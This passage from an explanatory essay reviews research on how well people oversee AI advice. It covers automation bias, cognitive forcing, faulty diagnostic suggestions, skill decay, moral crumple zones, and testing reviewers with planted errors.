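People removed 17 more AI errors than they introduced per 100 bird pictures, but introduced 4 more than they removed per 100 hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would be another reason a check gets harder to justify as the AI improves.

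Combinations of people and AI also did better when they created something, such as a text or picture, than when they chose between fixed options (g = 0.19 against −0.27). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not.

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and read the newer experiments, and their October version covers 420 papers. People with generative AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. Without that test, a study of hotel reviews would show a rise from 55% to 69%, and the arrangement would look like a success.

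People and AI tended to do better together when they handled different parts of the task. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, so this does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and the AI agents may have made mistakes in the rest.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to interrupt the habit of accepting whatever an AI suggests. In their randomised experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs: they answered first and could then revise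 their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, participants followed the suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a delay.

The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

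| Design | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people who had never seen the suggestion still did far better on those meals. Cognitive forcing also barely changed the overall score, apparently because participants rejected more good suggestions as well as more bad ones. Their accuracy rose 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and fell about 5 when it was right. At those rates, cognitive forcing reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With a more accurate AI, the technique would make sense mainly where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

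Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which used cognitive forcing, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Participants did find these designs significantly more complex than the ordinary ones. But when they rated on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, cognitive forcing scored 3.62 and the ordinary designs 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. A clearer pattern was that people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong.

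The benefit was also uneven. Among participants who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got both the ingredient and the replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Cognitive forcing may therefore help an office's most careful reviewers more than the rest.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. This may be because thinking longer does not help much when there is nothing to check the prediction against, whereas a person who looks again at a picture of a meal may notice rice they had missed.

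### When explanations help

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. One likely reason for the difference is that "explanation" covers very different things. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, totalling 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

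*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. A partial explanation, meant to make people think for themselves, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but a full explanation reduced it more. A person who can see every step of a suggested route can check it by adding up the distances, and hiding some of them makes that harder.

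Most explanations of a fraud score or a diagnosis can't be checked in this way. Sánchez points out that explanations computed after a prediction are approximations, and different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same output. A persuasive explanation may therefore make people trust the system more without helping them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

### Physicians given faulty advice

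Physicians are trained to question a diagnosis, but they do not always make good use of an AI that outperforms them. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through written cases with their usual resources, and one group also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* cites a later trial on managing patients' care, in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions, but they still did no better than the model alone.

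*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how wrong advice from ChatGPT affects physicians' diagnoses. In mid-2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either correct advice in all six cases or advice with serious errors in three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT and that the group with faulty advice scored significantly lower.

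So the course did not fully protect physicians from faulty advice. It may still have helped, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. The difference between the two groups also combines two effects. Physicians with faulty advice lost the help that the other group received, and some may have abandoned a diagnosis they would have got right alone. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated these effects.

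Specific warnings may do more than general training. In three experiments with medical tasks, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that warning people about the AI's errors and biases made them less likely to adopt its biases. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Chatbots routinely display a notice that they can make mistakes, and a notice that looks the same every day is easy to ignore.

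### Time pressure and accountability

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. They had a time limit for half of the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct estimate to follow wrong advice. The time limit made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent.

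A measure called the weight of advice helps to explain this. If I is a person's initial estimate, A the AI's and F the final one, the weight is

(F − I) / (A − I).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates 30% and the AI wrongly suggests 70%. With a weight of 0.5, the final estimate is 50%, which is 20 points too high. If time pressure raises the weight to 0.7, the final estimate is 58%, which is 28 points too high. The pathologist has accepted bad advice once in both cases, but the larger error could matter more for treatment.

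The experts relied more on the AI when time was short, and the more experienced ones relied on it less. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may account for some of the improvement with AI. With only 28 participants, the study could also have missed a modest rise in how often people accepted wrong advice.

Research on accountability is older and comes mainly from aviation. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. But two years earlier, Mosier and others had found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots in an experiment. The pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors,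 but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

Naming someone as responsible, as an accounts office might do for wrong payments, may therefore have little effect on experienced staff who already take their work seriously. It probably also matters what they are held responsible for, because a reviewer whose manager counts completed cases has a reason to approve them quickly.

### Overseeing an AI that discriminates

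A person can be accountable, experienced and unhurried and still miss an error that is invisible in any single case. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, reports an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

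Suppose an AI recommends 60% of equally qualified men and 45% of equally qualified women. A recruiter who reviews ten of each would typically see it recommend about six men and four or five women, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Someone would have to compare hundreds of decisions to find the pattern, which is a job for the organisation rather than the recruiter.

In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. This suggests that some would not have corrected the bias even if they had noticed it. If so, telling staff to "watch out for discrimination" would achieve little unless the employer also made clear that it welcomed overrides for that reason.

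### How radiologists questioned an opaque output

Experiments rarely show what professionals do when an AI disagrees with them on an ordinary working day. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), by Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, is a field study, without random assignment, of radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones.

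In all three departments, the AI's results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came without an explanation, which left the radiologist less certain. Only one department consistently used the results. Its radiologists had developed what the researchers call interrogation practices, ways of working out how the AI's result related to their own judgement. They could do this without knowing how the model worked, by using their own knowledge of the images to look for something that might explain the difference. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the AI's results did not inform their final decisions.

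Interrogation takes time. Suppose a radiologist reads 60 scans a day at five minutes each, and the AI's reading differs from the radiologist's on 12 of them. Looking into each difference for four minutes adds 48 minutes, enough to read nine or ten more scans. A department that bought the AI to save time may not want to use it this way. But without these checks, it risks paying for a system that its radiologists either ignore or follow without knowing why.

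The study describes how radiologists reached their judgements but does not show that the department that engaged with the AI was more accurate. A radiologist can spend four minutes finding a convincing reason for the wrong conclusion, as a nurse can when defending a sepsis alarm. Still, the radiologists who engaged with the AI could at least learn from its strengths and weaknesses.

### Skills that may fade

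A reviewer's ability to catch errors may decline as the AI takes over more of the work. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which AI that points out adenomas during the procedure raised the share of patients with at least one detected, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

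As Sánchez reports, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared procedures done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres began using it and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists' detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was not randomised, so the drop may have other causes. For example, the patients examined without AI after it was introduced may have differed from those examined before. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of procedures. The endoscopists may have become less attentive without a prompt rather than lost skill, and that would be easier to reverse.

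If the drop is real, whether a centre gains overall depends on how often it uses the AI. Suppose the AI adds 9 points when it is on, and routine use causes a 6-point drop when it is off. The centre then gains overall if it uses the AI in more than 40% of procedures. A hospital with AI in every room might accept the drop, but it would matter if the system failed or the endoscopists moved to a hospital without AI.

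Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators of highly automated systems get the least practice but have to step in when something goes badly wrong. They recommend that organisations rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and reserve work for them that keeps up their skills. These proposals are sensible, but the position paper does not test whether they work.

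### Oversight as an excuse

A rule that requires human oversight can do harm if reviewers often miss errors. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that they assign people tasks that, on the available evidence, people cannot perform. He argues that the policies still make it look as if someone has dealt with the risks. Governments can then adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that they might otherwise have had to reject, and agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for the consequences.

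Green's first claim is too sweeping if it applies to every kind of oversight. People improved on the AI at recognising birds, and radiologists in the MASAI trial dismissed most of the AI's highest-risk flags without losing the benefit of the rest. His second claim is harder to answer. If a legislature requires "human oversight" without specifying what the person must be able to catch, it cannot know whether the requirement protects anyone.

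Responsibility may also shift to the reviewer. Elish, who studied the nurses at Duke, had earlier coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to handle a situation that automation had given them little practice with.

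Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, found a similar mismatch in everyday office work. They interviewed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management. The physicians could reject the AI's advice, but the bank employees had to explain loan decisions that an automated system had made, often without knowing the reasons for them. One said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Some knew of circumstances that the system had apparently ignored, such as a bankruptcy after a natural disaster, but had few ways to record them or change the result.

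In management, people were formally allowed to depart from the AI's recommendations but had to justify doing so, while following them needed no justification. One interviewee said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". An employer could correct this imbalance by asking for a short reason in both cases, at least for a sample of decisions. The sixteen interviews show that a person can be formally in the loop while having almost no influence on the outcome, though they cannot show how common such arrangements are.

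### Testing the reviewers

The usual reply to Green is that organisations should make oversight effective rather than give it up. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and others: the overseer can intervene, knows enough to recognise a problem, controls their own actions (is not exhausted, for example) and wants to do the job properly. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, similarly warn that if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, oversight exists in name only.

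An organisation can easily check some of these conditions. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. Calculating the time per answer beforehand would have shown that the task required sampling or triage.

Besides better working conditions, Green wants government agencies to have to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. He proposes that the public should then be able to review the agency's case. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, although many existing checks would probably fail such a test.

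The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors would be to plant known ones, as a software company could do in code review. Airport security already uses a similar method, with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planted errors show whether a reviewer who never overrides the AI is checking its work and finding nothing wrong, or not checking at all. Records of approvals without comment look the same in both cases. An organisation also needs to count how many correct outputs reviewers overturn, because otherwise it will reward people who reject everything.

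Small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%, so it may be better to pool results for a whole team. The planted errors should also be about as rare and as subtle as real ones. If one case in five contains an obvious mistake, reviewers will soon expect mistakes, and their score will be a poor guide to how well they do on an ordinary day, when one case in a hundred is wrong.

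Sánchez suggests two more measures that hospitals could evaluate: how often clinicians disagree with the AI, and how well they perform without it. Measuring performance without the AI could reveal a decline like the one in Poland before a system failure exposes it. Neither measure is yet a proven safety indicator.

An organisation needs to test separately whether reviewers have the authority to overrule the machine. It could follow up a sample of overrides to see whether they changed the final decision, how long they took and whether the reviewer had to defend them to a manager. The bank employees whom Lee and colleagues interviewed might spot planted errors well, but customers would benefit only if the bank also let its employees correct the decision.
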